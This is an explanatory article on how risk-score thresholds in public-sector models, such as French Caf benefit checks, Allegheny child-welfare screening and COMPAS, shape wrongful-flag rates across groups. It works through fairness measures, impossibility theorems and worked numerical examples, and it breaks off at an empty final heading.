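# Classification thresholds and fairness audits of public-sector risk models

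## How a risk score becomes a flag

A public-sector risk model is a statistical model that uses administrative records to estimate how likely a person or household is to have a particular problem, such as an overpaid benefit, an understated tax return, a child in danger at home or a long spell without work. Public bodies use these estimates, or scores, to decide whom to check and whom to offer help, since they rarely have the staff to check or help everyone. The model flags a person whose score is at or above a set threshold, and an official then decides what to do about the flag. Some flags are wrongful, meaning that the person flagged does not have the problem, and some people who do have it are not flagged. A fairness audit examines whether these errors affect some groups, such as women, foreign nationals or the young, more than others.

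### From the records to the official

The French family-benefit offices, known as the Caf, pay benefits to 13.8 million households each month, based largely on what those households declare about their income, work and family. Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) gives a fairly full account of the model the offices use to look for declarations with errors. The model's builders chose to predict overpayments of at least €600 running over at least six months. They took 12,000 case files from random checks, found such an overpayment in 18% of them, and fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of characteristics into a probability. The characteristics include benefit amount, income, the age of the children and recent changes in the file. Every household gets a new score each month.

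Inspectors work down a list of households ranked by risk score, and no fixed score triggers a check. They also use other information, and they may skip a household because it is off that day's route. They cannot check a household again until a minimum interval has passed.

The link between score and action is tighter in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of possible child neglect use a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. The tool was built to predict whether a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes two cut-offs. By default, staff investigate if the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, and they close the report without investigating if the score is 12 or less and all the children are at least 7. Supervisors can override either default and regularly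 do. An early study that the department cites found that they overrode about a quarter of the investigations the tool would have made mandatory. When a fault corrupted some scores in the tool's first year, the screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the wrong ones on their screens.

In the United Kingdom, officials who review requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, do not learn that a model sent them the case, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*. A gap between groups can arise in the model's flags or in the officials' decisions, so an auditor has to count the two separately.

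### Oversight use and support use

When agencies use risk scores for oversight, as in benefit checks, child-welfare screening and tax audits, a flag leads to scrutiny. At the US Internal Revenue Service, a model ranks tax returns from highest to lowest risk score, the news site FedScoop reported. A person reviews the case before the agency decides whether to audit, according to an official diagram that the personal-finance site Money described.

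When a risk model is used for support, people who are flagged receive help, such as job counselling, tutoring, housing or a place in a care programme. Employment services have the longest experience with this use. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021) distinguishes services that let caseworkers choose whom to support, services that apply set rules, such as a minimum time out of work, and services that use a statistical model. The employment service in Flanders has used risk scores only to decide which job seekers to contact first, while Austria's proposed to concentrate support on one of three groups and offer the other two little, as *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) recounts. Germany has discussed such tools since the early 2000s but still relies on caseworkers, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026).

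Whom an error harms depends on what the flag is used for. In a benefit check, a wrongful flag puts an honest claimant through an inspection. In job counselling, a wrongful flag gives an adviser's time to somebody who would have found work anyway, and the person worse off is someone who needed the adviser but was not flagged.

The model does not determine whether a flag leads to investigation or help. Caf also uses its data to find households that may be missing out on benefits, and Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* lists services and referrals alongside formal investigation as possible staff responses. The auditor therefore has to find out what happens to people after they are flagged.

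### Counting the errors in one group

Suppose group A has 1,000 people, 181 of whom have the problem. The agency sets the threshold at a risk of 40%, and the model flags 200 people.

| Group A | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the problem | 96 correct flags | 85 missed cases | 181 |
| Does not have the problem | 104 wrongful flags | 715 people rightly left alone | 819 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

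All the usual measures are fractions of these numbers. They differ mostly in what stands below the line.

| Measure | Definition | Group A |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group that has the problem | 181/1,000 = 18.1% |
| Selection rate | Share of the group that the model flags | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| False positive rate | Among people without the problem, the share whom the model flags | 104/819 = 12.7% |
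| False negative rate | Among people with the problem, the share whom the model does not flag | 85/181 = 47.0% |
| Precision | Among the people whom the model flags, the share who have the problem | 96/200 = 48% |
| False positive share | Wrongful flags as a share of everyone in the group | 104/1,000 = 10.4% |

The same 104 wrongly flagged people are counted in several of these figures. An honest member of group A has a 12.7% risk of being wrongly flagged. For a member picked at random, honest or not, the risk is 10.4%. Inspectors will find nothing wrong in 52% of flagged files, which is 100% minus the precision. A press release and a critic can cite different percentages and both be correct, so an audit should always give the denominator.

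The measures also need different data. The agency can calculate the selection rate without knowing any outcomes. For precision and the false positive share, it needs outcomes for only the 200 flagged people, since the false positive share equals the selection rate times one minus the precision (20% × 52% = 10.4%). To calculate either error rate, the agency must also know how many of the 800 others have the problem, and it does not learn this from ordinary casework.

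Researchers have names for the requirement that some of these measures be equal across groups. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) call equal selection rates "statistical parity" and equal false positive rates "predictive equality".

### Calibration

Calibration is a property of the score and does not depend on where the threshold is set. If the score is calibrated, people with the same score have the problem equally often whichever group they belong to. In the worked example the score also equals this frequency, so 40 of every 100 people with a score of 40% have the problem.

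A risk score can correspond to the same outcome rate in every group without being equal to that rate. For example, COMPAS scores defendants in US courts from 1 to 10, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that defendants who score 7 reoffend at twice the rate of those who score 3. A 7 does not mean a 7% or 70% chance of reoffending, but it could still mean the same thing for every group. The same is true of Allegheny's scale of 1 to 20. Officials can use such scales to rank people, but they can't tell how likely the problem is until someone has worked out how often it occurs at each score.

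Where the score does equal the frequency, the counts in the table can be calculated from the scores. The 200 flagged people in group A have an average score of 48%, so about 96 of them should have the problem. But calibration alone does not make a model useful. A model that gave all 1,000 people a score of 18.1% would be perfectly calibrated for group A but of no use to an inspector, because every file would have the same score.

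### A threshold from costs

The 40% in the example comes from a judgement about what flags are worth. Let *b* be the value of flagging a person who has the problem, compared with leaving that person alone, and let *c* be the cost of flagging a person who does not. If a person's risk is *p*, a flag has an expected value of

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*

and this is above zero when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). With *c* = 1 and *b* = 1.5 the threshold is 1/2.5, or 40%. In group A the 96 correct flags are then worth 144 and the 104 wrongful ones cost 104, which leaves a gain of 40. A lower threshold would bring in people whose flags cost more, on average, than they return.

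The rule has a long history in medicine. *The threshold model revisited* explains that Pauker and Kassirer set the threshold at the probability of disease where treating and not treating a patient have the same expected value. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gave the general version for machine learning, which is to predict the class with the lowest expected cost.

Only the ratio of the two values matters, and an auditor can calculate it from the threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were less. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. An auditor can do the same calculation for an agency that has never discussed the harms and benefits of flagging.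 A fraud team that flags at a risk of 80% is acting as if a wrongful flag did four times as much harm as a correct one does good. If it flags at 20%, it is acting as if the good were four times the harm. Either threshold may be defensible, but someone should be able to explain why it was chosen.

When a model is used to offer support, *c* is often small, which lowers the threshold. *Preparing for the bedside* describes a postpartum depression model whose developers set the threshold below 50% because they assumed that follow-up would do minimal harm at a tolerable cost.

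Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, if no fairness constraint applies, a single threshold for everyone yields the greatest total benefit. They were writing about detention before trial, and their basic model treats every violent crime as equally harmful and every detention as equally burdensome. The first assumption fits benefits and taxes poorly, because a €600 overpayment and a €6,000 one both count as the problem being predicted. The congressional watchdog GAO noted that the US tax agency had judged a pilot by the revenue its audits brought in, which reflects the size of the noncompliance as well as whether there was any. The burden of a wrongful check is even harder to measure, because much of it, in lost time and worry, falls on the claimant and never enters the agency's accounts. An agency that relies on its own books will therefore tend to set *c* too low and flag too many people.

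### A threshold from the number of staff

Many agencies work down the ranked list until they have as many cases as their staff can handle, without ever making this calculation. The score at which they stop is a capacity threshold.

If group A is an office's entire caseload and the office has staff for 200 checks, it stops at 40% and the two methods agree. With staff for 100, it must stop at a higher score, so it makes fewer wrongful flags but misses more cases. With staff for 400, it could go well below 40%, but by its own valuation the extra checks would do more harm than good.

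*Operationalizing Fairness* (Singh, Kalita and Singh, 2026) combines the two methods in one rule. If an agency can act on at most a share *C* of people, the capacity threshold is the lowest score that would flag no more than that share. The agency then uses the higher of this threshold and the one it would prefer with unlimited staff. The paper derives the preferred threshold from weights on the two error rates and on the gap between groups, but *c*/(*b* + *c*) would work just as well. In experiments on three datasets, the capacity limit set the final threshold in over 80% of the configurations tested. That figure depends on the limits chosen for the experiments, and it does not show how often real agencies run short of staff.

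In 2024 the previous version of the French Caf model led to 166,000 checks, or about one for every 83 households. If 18% of households have a large overpayment, as in the random sample, that is roughly 2.5 million households. Even if every check had found one of them, the checks would have reached fewer than 7%. By this rough estimate, the false negative rate would be above 93% however good the model was.

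Capacity can also be measured in money. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) models US tax audits under a budget of $125 million, the estimated average yearly cost of audits from 2010 to 2014. Because some audits take far more of an examiner's time than others, the budget is best spent on the returns with the highest expected yield per dollar. A return with a high risk score can therefore be passed over for a lower-scoring one that costs less to audit.

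A capacity threshold moves whenever the budget or staffing changes, often without anyone deciding to move it. Caf expects to shift inspectors towards checks from its model, and it notes that doing more checks means going further down the list, so the checks concentrate less on the populations most at risk. The effect on groups can be large. In a numerical example in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026), an agency that wants to reach as many people in need as possible gives all its help to one group when it can serve 1% of the population. When it can serve 15%, the other group receives some of the help, but less than a fifth.

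This leaves an auditor of such a model with two questions. How does the choice of threshold change the rate of wrongful flags in different groups, and when does it change which group has the higher rate? What should the auditor measure, and require of the agency, before the model goes into use?

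## Two groups under one threshold

Suppose the agency also serves group B, in which 111 of 1,000 people have the problem. The model scores both groups, using the same threshold for everyone. Singh and colleagues also require a single threshold in their method because anti-discrimination law can forbid separate cut-offs for different groups. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) defend a single threshold as fair because it treats people with the same risk alike, regardless of group. It can still produce far more wrongful flags in one group than in the other.

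### Groups A and B

The example model gives only five scores. Because the scores are calibrated, multiplying a score by the number of people who received it gives the number of them who have the problem.

| Score | A: people | A: with the problem | A: without it | B: people | B: with the problem | B: without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | 15 | 285 | 500 | 25 | 475 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 270 | 300 | 30 | 270 |
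| 20% | 200 | 40 | 160 | 140 | 28 | 112 |
| 40% | 120 | 48 | 72 | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| 60% | 80 | 48 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 181 | 819 | 1,000 | 111 | 889 |

The base rate is 18.1% in group A and 11.1% in group B. The groups differ only in how many people have each score. A has four times as many people as B with a score of 60%, while half of B has a score of 5%. In a real caseload the counts would vary by chance, so an audit would also need confidence intervals.

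At a threshold of 40%, the model flags everyone who scores 40% or 60%. In group A, 72 + 32 = 104 of these people do not have the problem. There are 819 people in A without the problem, so the false positive rate is 104/819, the 12.7% found earlier. In group B, the rate is (24 + 8)/889 = 32/889, or 3.6%. The same calculation gives the rates at the other thresholds.

| Threshold | A: wrongful flags | B: wrongful flags | A: false positive rate | B: false positive rate | Ratio, A to B | Difference, in points |
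|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32 | 8 | 3.9% | 0.9% | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 104 | 32 | 12.7% | 3.6% | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| 20% | 264 | 144 | 32.2% | 16.2% | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 10% | 534 | 414 | 65.2% | 46.6% | 1.4 | 18.6 |

At each of these thresholds, an honest member of A is more likely to be wrongly flagged than an honest member of B. This is because A becomes more common relative to B as the score rises, which is not true of every pair of groups. The size of the gap varies with the threshold, so staffing alone can change it. An office with staff for 100 checks across both groups would set its threshold at 60%, and one with staff for 600 would set it at 20%.

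The pattern also appears when scores can take any value between 0 and 1, rather than only five values. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) simulated 20,000 people in two equal groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, using a score that was calibrated by construction. At a threshold of 50%, the false positive rates were 26.7% and 9.3%. The group with the higher base rate had the higher false positive rate at every threshold shared by both groups.

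### Ratios and differences

As the threshold falls from 60% to 10%, the two groups' false positive rates look more equal by their ratio, which drops from 4.3 to 1.4, but less equal by their difference, which grows from 3.0 to 18.6 points. Suppose one auditor accepts a ratio of up to 1.5 and another accepts a difference of up to 5 points. Of the four thresholds, only 10% passes the ratio test and only 60% passes the difference test, so the two auditors would recommend moving the threshold in opposite directions.

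Both difference and ratio tests are in use. *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias* (2020) notes that any group fairness measure can take either form. Singh and colleagues use a difference, as does *Access Denied* (2025) in its case studies of auditing. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) describes a ratio test called the 80% rule, which comes from the law on selection procedures and treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of disparate impact.

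The difference and the ratio disagree because the ratio equals one plus the difference divided by the lower rate. When the threshold falls from 60% to 40%, B's rate quadruples, from 0.9% to 3.6%. To keep the ratio at 4.3, the difference would also have to quadruple, from 3.0 to 12.0 points, but it reaches only 9.1, so the ratio falls. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015) give the general condition in *Measuring health disparities*: when both rates rise, the difference grows while the ratio falls if the difference grows by a smaller proportion than the lower rate.

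Conversely, when both rates fall, the gap between them can shrink while their ratio grows. Moonesinghe and Beckles cite infant deaths in the United States, where the gap between the Black and white rates shrank from 17.1 per 1,000 births in 1950 to 9.1 in 1988, while the Black rate went from 64% above the white rate to 107% above it.

The ratio in the 80% rule also depends on whether the auditor compares the share of each group that the model flags or the share it does not flag. In either case, the auditor divides the smaller of the two groups' shares by the larger.

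| Threshold | Flagged: A | Flagged: B | Ratio of shares flagged | Ratio of shares left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 2% | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 40% | 20% | 6% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 40% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 70% | 50% | 0.71 | 0.60 |

If the ratio is calculated from flags, the model fails at all four thresholds and comes closest to passing at 10%. If it is calculated from the people not flagged, the model passes at 60% and 40% and does worst at 10%. Not being flagged is the favourable outcome when a flag leads to a fraud check, but being flagged is favourable when it leads to help. An agency that reports "the ratio" without saying which outcome it counted omits a choice that can decide whether the model passes.

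Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, argues that none of these measures alone can show whether the forces separating two groups have grown stronger or weaker. In one example, lowering the pass mark of a test cuts two groups' failure rates from 37% and 20% to 13% and 5%. The ratio rises from 1.85 to 2.60 and the difference falls from 17 points to 8, although nobody's ability has changed. Scanlan proposes instead estimating the gap between the groups' averages in standard deviations, assuming that both distributions are bell-shaped. For the false positive rates of A and B, this estimate stays between 0.48 and 0.66 at all four thresholds, varying much less than the ratio.

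That helps an auditor tell whether a gap has widened only because the agency moved its threshold. But it is of little use for judging the burden of the checks, which depends on how many people are inspected. The difference in false positive rates is easier to interpret for this purpose. Of every 100 honest people in each group, the model flags 3 more in A than in B at a threshold of 60%, and nearly 19 more at 10%.

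Measuring disparity as a difference in rates can also mislead when an agency can check very few people. The French Caf model led to about one check for every 83 households. Suppose all of those checks were wrongful and fell on the same half of the population. If 18% of the households in each half had a large overpayment, the false positive rates would differ by only about 3 points between the halves. The model would pass a test that tolerates a 5-point difference, even though one half bore all the wrongful checks.

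Moonesinghe and Beckles recommend looking at both the ratio and the difference. An audit can make that easy by publishing both groups' rates at each threshold, so that readers can calculate either measure. It should also consider how high the rates are, because they are easy to equalize at extreme thresholds. At a threshold of 5%, the model in the example flags everyone, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the difference is zero, but all 1,708 people without the problem are wrongly flagged.

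### Missed cases

While A has more wrongful flags, the model misses a larger share of the people in B who have the problem.

| Threshold | A: missed cases | B: missed cases | A: false negative rate | B: false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 133 | 99 | 73% | 89% |
| 40% | 85 | 83 | 47% | 75% |
| 20% | 45 | 55 | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 15 | 25 | 8% | 23% |

At a threshold of 40%, the model misses 85 of the 181 people with the problem in A and 83 of the 111 in B. Most people in B have low scores, including 55 of the 111 with the problem, who score only 5% or 10%. In a fraud check, overpayments are therefore more likely to go unnoticed in B than in A. If the flag brought help, people in B who needed it would be more likely to go without.

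Lowering the threshold reduces the false negative rate in both groups, but by a larger proportion in A. B's rate is 1.2 times A's at a threshold of 60% and 2.7 times A's at 10%. An agency that lowers its threshold to bring the ratio of false positive rates closer to 1 therefore moves the ratio of false negative rates further from 1.

The same opposition appeared in the dispute over COMPAS, the score for US defendants. Darapaneni and colleagues recount that the news organisation ProPublica examined 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, the tool labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it labelled 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants low-risk.

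### Precision under a calibrated score

In the example, flags are equally reliable in both groups only at the top threshold, even though the score is calibrated.

| Threshold | A: flagged | A: precision | B: flagged | B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 60% | 20 | 60% |
| 40% | 200 | 48% | 60 | 47% |
| 20% | 400 | 34% | 200 | 28% |
| 10% | 700 | 24% | 500 | 17% |

Benger and Ligett (2026) show in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that the precision of a calibrated model is the average score of the people it flags. At a threshold of 60%, everyone flagged has a score of 60%, so precision is 60% in both groups. The model is calibrated at each score, but at a threshold of 20% the flagged people have three different scores, in proportions that differ between the groups. The score is 20% for half of those flagged in A and for 70% of those flagged in B, so precision is 34% in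 A and 28% in B.

Economists and statisticians call this infra-marginality. The threshold determines what happens to people at the margin, whose scores are close to it, while precision and the error rates also depend on people far from it. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates this with police searches. In its hypothetical example, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. If officers search every driver with at least a 10% chance, they will find contraband on 75% of the white drivers they search and 50% of the Black drivers, although they apply the same standard to both.

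Under a common test for discrimination, those results would suggest that officers search Black drivers on weaker suspicion. A and B both face a threshold of 20%, but the same test would wrongly suggest a lower threshold for B, because B's flags are correct less often. The false positive rates would wrongly suggest a lower threshold for A.

Such figures can also hide a real double standard. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations in which police search 71% of "red" drivers and find contraband in 39% of those searches, while for "blue" drivers the rates are 64% and 44%. The search threshold for red drivers is 30% in both situations. The threshold for blue drivers is 35% in the first, so police treat red drivers more harshly, and 25% in the second, so they treat blue drivers more harshly. Because the search and success rates are identical in both situations, they can't show which group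 is treated more harshly. An auditor therefore needs the agency's decision rule and the scores in each group, as well as the results of the agency's checks.

Equal precision does not bring equal false positive rates either. At the 60% threshold precision is the same in both groups, yet A's false positive rate is 4.3 times B's. An identity that Darapaneni and colleagues take from the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explains the number:

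false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

Here *p* is the base rate. The first term is 1.77 times as large in A as in B, because the problem is more common in A. The middle term is the same for both groups at this threshold. The last term is 2.45 times as large in A, because the model identifies 26.5% of A's cases and only 10.8% of B's. The product of the three terms is therefore 4.3 times as large in A (1.77 × 2.45).

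A higher false positive rate is therefore weak evidence that a model predicts badly for a group. Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted their own model of violent reoffending to the Broward County data and measured how often it ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender. It did so 76% of the time for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants, despite a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants. They conclude that error rates are poor measures of fairness. This is a persuasive argument against treating a gap in false positive rates as proof of a double standard, but it does less to settle whether the honest members of A should bear so many more checks. It also relies on risk estimates that are accurate for both groups, and Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that arrest records can overstate the risk of a group that the police arrest more readily.

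### Counting people

Rates describe the risk to an individual, but an agency also needs to know how many people it will wrongly flag. Lowering the threshold from 60% to 10% reduces the ratio of false positive rates from 4.3 to 1.4 but raises the total number of wrongful flags from 40 to 948. The lower ratio does not help members of A, who are wrongly flagged 534 times instead of 32.

The group with more wrongful flags can even have the lower rate of them. Suppose B had 9,000 people, with the same spread of scores. At a threshold of 40%, it would have 288 wrongful flags to A's 104, and most of the complaints reaching the agency would probably come from B. An honest member of A would still be 3.5 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Counts and rates also differ for missed cases in the original example. At 40%, the model misses 85 people in A and 83 in B, although the miss rates are 47% and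 75%.

A group's false positive rate can also fall when just as many people are wrongly flagged. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who begin to charge many Black people with minor drug offences. The new defendants have a low risk of violence, so judges release them before trial. The false positive rate for Black defendants falls because more of them would not reoffend, while the number wrongly detained stays the same. In the worked example, adding 500 people with a score of 5% to group A would add 475 people without the problem. At a threshold of 40%, A's false positive rate would drop from 12.7% to 8.0%, but the agency would still wrongly flag the same 104 people.

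## When the wrongly flagged group stays the same and when it changes

In the example, group A has the higher false positive rate at every threshold. COMPAS produced the same pattern among US defendants. The debate over this pattern led to theorems that help explain when a new threshold can change which group has the higher rate.

### The COMPAS dispute

Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) started the dispute by reporting the racial gap in COMPAS's false positive rates in *Machine Bias*. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts, treating a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a flag. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (44.85%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.45%) scored 5 or more.

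Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that the tool was fair because its flags were equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica's counts roughly support the claim of equal reliability, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants went on to reoffend. Other critics thought the threshold was too low, but counting only scores of 8 or more raised the ratio between the groups' false positive rates from about two to about three. At that threshold, ProPublica found rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

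Northpointe compared precision, while ProPublica compared error rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that when base rates differ, an imperfect tool with equal precision in both groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates.

### Why the measures conflict

The proof rests on the identity that explained the gap between A and B at the 60% threshold. Correct flags amount to *p* × (1 − FNR) of a group, where *p* is the base rate and FNR the false negative rate. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrongful ones. Multiplying the two gives the false positive share, and dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share of the group without the problem, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

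FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

For group A at a threshold of 40%, the first term is 181/819, or 0.221. Precision is 48%, so there are 52/48, or 1.083, wrongful flags for each correct one. The model flags 53.0% of the people with the problem. Multiplying these three values gives 0.127, which matches the 12.7% found by counting.

If precision is the same in two groups and *p* is not, at least one of the error rates must differ. In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. This difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended (72% against 52%), which multiplies the ratio by 1.38. Precision was slightly higher for Black defendants, which multiplies it by 0.85. The three factors together give the observed ratio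 of 1.91.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in building ProPublica's dataset raised the overall reoffending rate, or base rate, from 36.2% to 45.1%. The extra reoffenders also raised the precision. They hardly affected the false positive rate, which depends only on people who did not reoffend. The false negative rate also hardly changes, provided the extra reoffenders have much the same scores as the others. An audit sample with too many proven cases would cause the same distortion.

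Chouldechova's result concerns flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They set three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, the average score among people with the problem is the same in both groups, and so is the average among people without it. All three can hold together only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

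A little algebra shows why. Let *x* be the average score of the people in a group who have the problem and *y* the average score of those who do not. If the score is calibrated, the average over the whole group equals the base rate, so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*. Rearranging gives

*y* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*)

Two groups with different base rates can have the same *x*, the average score of people with the problem, and the same *y*, the average score of people without it, only if prediction is perfect (*x* = 1 and *y* = 0). In the worked example, *x* is 33.0% in A and 21.1% in B, and *y* is 14.8% in A and 9.8% in B.

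Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

The conflict can also reappear in the decisions of officials who use the model. *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (Morgan and Pass, 2019) considers a decision-maker who sees both the model's output and the person's group. Outside the same two exceptions, if the output has equal error rates across groups, the same output corresponds to different risks in different groups, so in some decisions the decision-maker would do better by treating the groups differently. An agency that equalizes its model's error rates should therefore check whether its officials take flags from one group more seriously.

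These results rule out equality, but they don't determine which group will have the higher false positive rate. Suppose A and B both had a precision of 60%. Their false positive rates could still both be B's 0.9% if the model found only 6% of the cases in A and 11% of those in B. To predict the direction of the gap, an auditor also needs to know how the scores are distributed.

### When the direction is fixed

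Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, found two conditions that together determine which group is wrongly flagged more often. The first, monotone calibration, requires that the score is calibrated and that the problem becomes more common as the score rises. A scale of 1 to 10 can meet this condition. The second, a monotone likelihood ratio, requires that one group becomes steadily more common relative to the other as the score rises. In the worked example, the number of members of A for every member of B rises from 0.6 at a score of 5% to 1, 1.4, 3 and finally 4 at a score of 60%.

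Camp proved that if both conditions hold and the base rates differ, the model wrongly flags a larger share of honest people, and misses a smaller share of real cases, in the group where the problem is more common. This is true at every threshold that flags some people but not everyone. That group also has a higher selection rate, and its precision is at least as high as the other group's.

Because the score is calibrated, groups A and B have the same fraction of honest people at each score. As the score rises, members of A become more common relative to members of B, so honest members of A also become more common relative to honest members of B. The table shows what share of each group's honest members received each score.

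| Score | Honest members of A | Honest members of B | A's share divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.8% | 53.4% | 0.65 |
| 10% | 33.0% | 30.4% | 1.09 |
| 20% | 19.5% | 12.6% | 1.55 |
| 40% | 8.8% | 2.7% | 3.26 |
| 60% | 3.9% | 0.9% | 4.34 |

Both columns of shares add up to 100%, so A's share cannot be larger at every score. Since the ratio only rises with the score, it passes 1 once, between the scores of 5% and 10%. If the threshold is above that point, A has the larger share at every flagged score, so A's false positive rate is higher. If the threshold is below it, A has the smaller share at every unflagged score, so a larger share of A's honest members must be flagged.

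By the same argument, the model flags a larger share of people with the problem in A, so A has the lower false negative rate. A must also have the higher base rate, because more of its members have high scores and the problem is more common at high scores.

Camp's theorem also sets a minimum size for the gaps. At any threshold, the ratio of false negative rates is at least as large as the ratio of base rates, or the ratio of false positive rates is at least as large as the ratio between the shares of each group without the problem, or both. When base rates are far apart, therefore, no common threshold can make both gaps small. For COMPAS, the minimums are about 1.3 for false negatives and 1.25 for false positives. At ProPublica's threshold, white defendants' false negative rate was 1.7 times Black defendants', and Black defendants' false positive rate was 1.9 times white defendants', so both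 ratios exceeded their minimums.

Camp compared Black and white defendants at all ten COMPAS score levels to see whether the theorem applied. Reoffending rates were about the same for both groups at each level and generally rose with the score. The ratio of Black to white defendants also rose with the score. Given these two patterns, Black defendants would have had the higher false positive rate whatever threshold the county had set. Chouldechova's plots of the same data had shown unequal error rates across the range of thresholds.

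In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) looked for a monotone likelihood ratio in data on online loans, law school applicants, COMPAS and police stops. In all four, it held approximately but never exactly when they compared Black with white people and Hispanic with white people. They had to estimate the risks from incomplete records. For example, they had repayment records only for applicants who received loans. None of the datasets covered benefits or tax, where groups such as the self-employed and recent migrants may have very different kinds of records. An auditor should therefore check whether the condition holds instead of assuming it.

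The agency can do part of the check before it investigates anyone, because the likelihood ratio depends only on scores and group membership. Checking calibration requires outcomes. Camp warns against using the theorem to set an expected range for the gap, or as a reason not to look for harm. A gap that follows from the distribution of scores still affects real people, and how much weight it deserves is a separate question.

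### Two groups that change places

Groups C and D each have 1,000 people, and the model is calibrated for both. The problem affects 143 people in each group, a base rate of 14.3%.

| Score | C: people | D: people | C divided by D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 580 | 240 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 160 | 430 | 0.37 |
| 20% | 100 | 230 | 0.43 |
| 40% | 90 | 90 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 70 | 10 | 7.0 |

Group C has more people at both ends of the scale, while most of group D is in the middle. The likelihood ratio of C to D therefore falls and then rises along the scale, so it is not monotone.

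| Threshold | C: false positive rate | D: false positive rate | C: false negative rate | D: false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 71% | 96% |
| 40% | 9.6% | 6.8% | 45% | 71% |
| 20% | 18.9% | 28.2% | 31% | 38% |
| 10% | 35.7% | 73.4% | 20% | 8% |

At a threshold of 40%, the model wrongly flags 82 of the 857 honest people in C and 58 of the 857 in D. Lowering the threshold to 20% also flags everyone who scores 20%, including 80 more honest people from C and 184 more from D, which gives D the higher false positive rate. An office with enough staff for 260 checks across the two groups would set the threshold at 40%, and one with enough staff for 590 would set it at 20%. With the same model and the same people, a larger budget could therefore reverse an audit's finding about which group is wrongly flagged more often.

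At 20%, D also has the higher false negative rate. The model makes both kinds of error more often in D because it separates people less well there. It gives 580 members of C its lowest score and 70 its highest, but gives two-thirds of D a score of 10% or 20%. This could happen if an agency had long, detailed records for one group and sparse ones for another. Gaebler and Goel likewise expect the likelihood ratio to be monotone when accurate decisions are about equally difficult in both groups, and describe monotonicity failing when one group's risks are more spread out.

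Under Camp's conditions, one group cannot have both a higher false positive rate and a higher false negative rate than the other at the same threshold. If an auditor finds such a group and the gaps are too large to be chance, the score is miscalibrated or the likelihood ratio is not monotone. The direction of the gap may then depend on the threshold.

The false positive rates differed and their order reversed even though C and D had equal base rates. In the exception that Kleinberg and colleagues identified, equal base rates make a calibrated score with balanced errors possible but do not guarantee it, and their simplest example gives everybody the same score. A reversal can also occur when base rates differ. If 100 people in C had a score and a risk of 10% instead of 5%, C's base rate would rise to 14.8%, above D's. At a threshold of 20%, C's false positive rate would still be well below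 D's, at 19.0% compared with 28.2%.

### Other ways the direction can change

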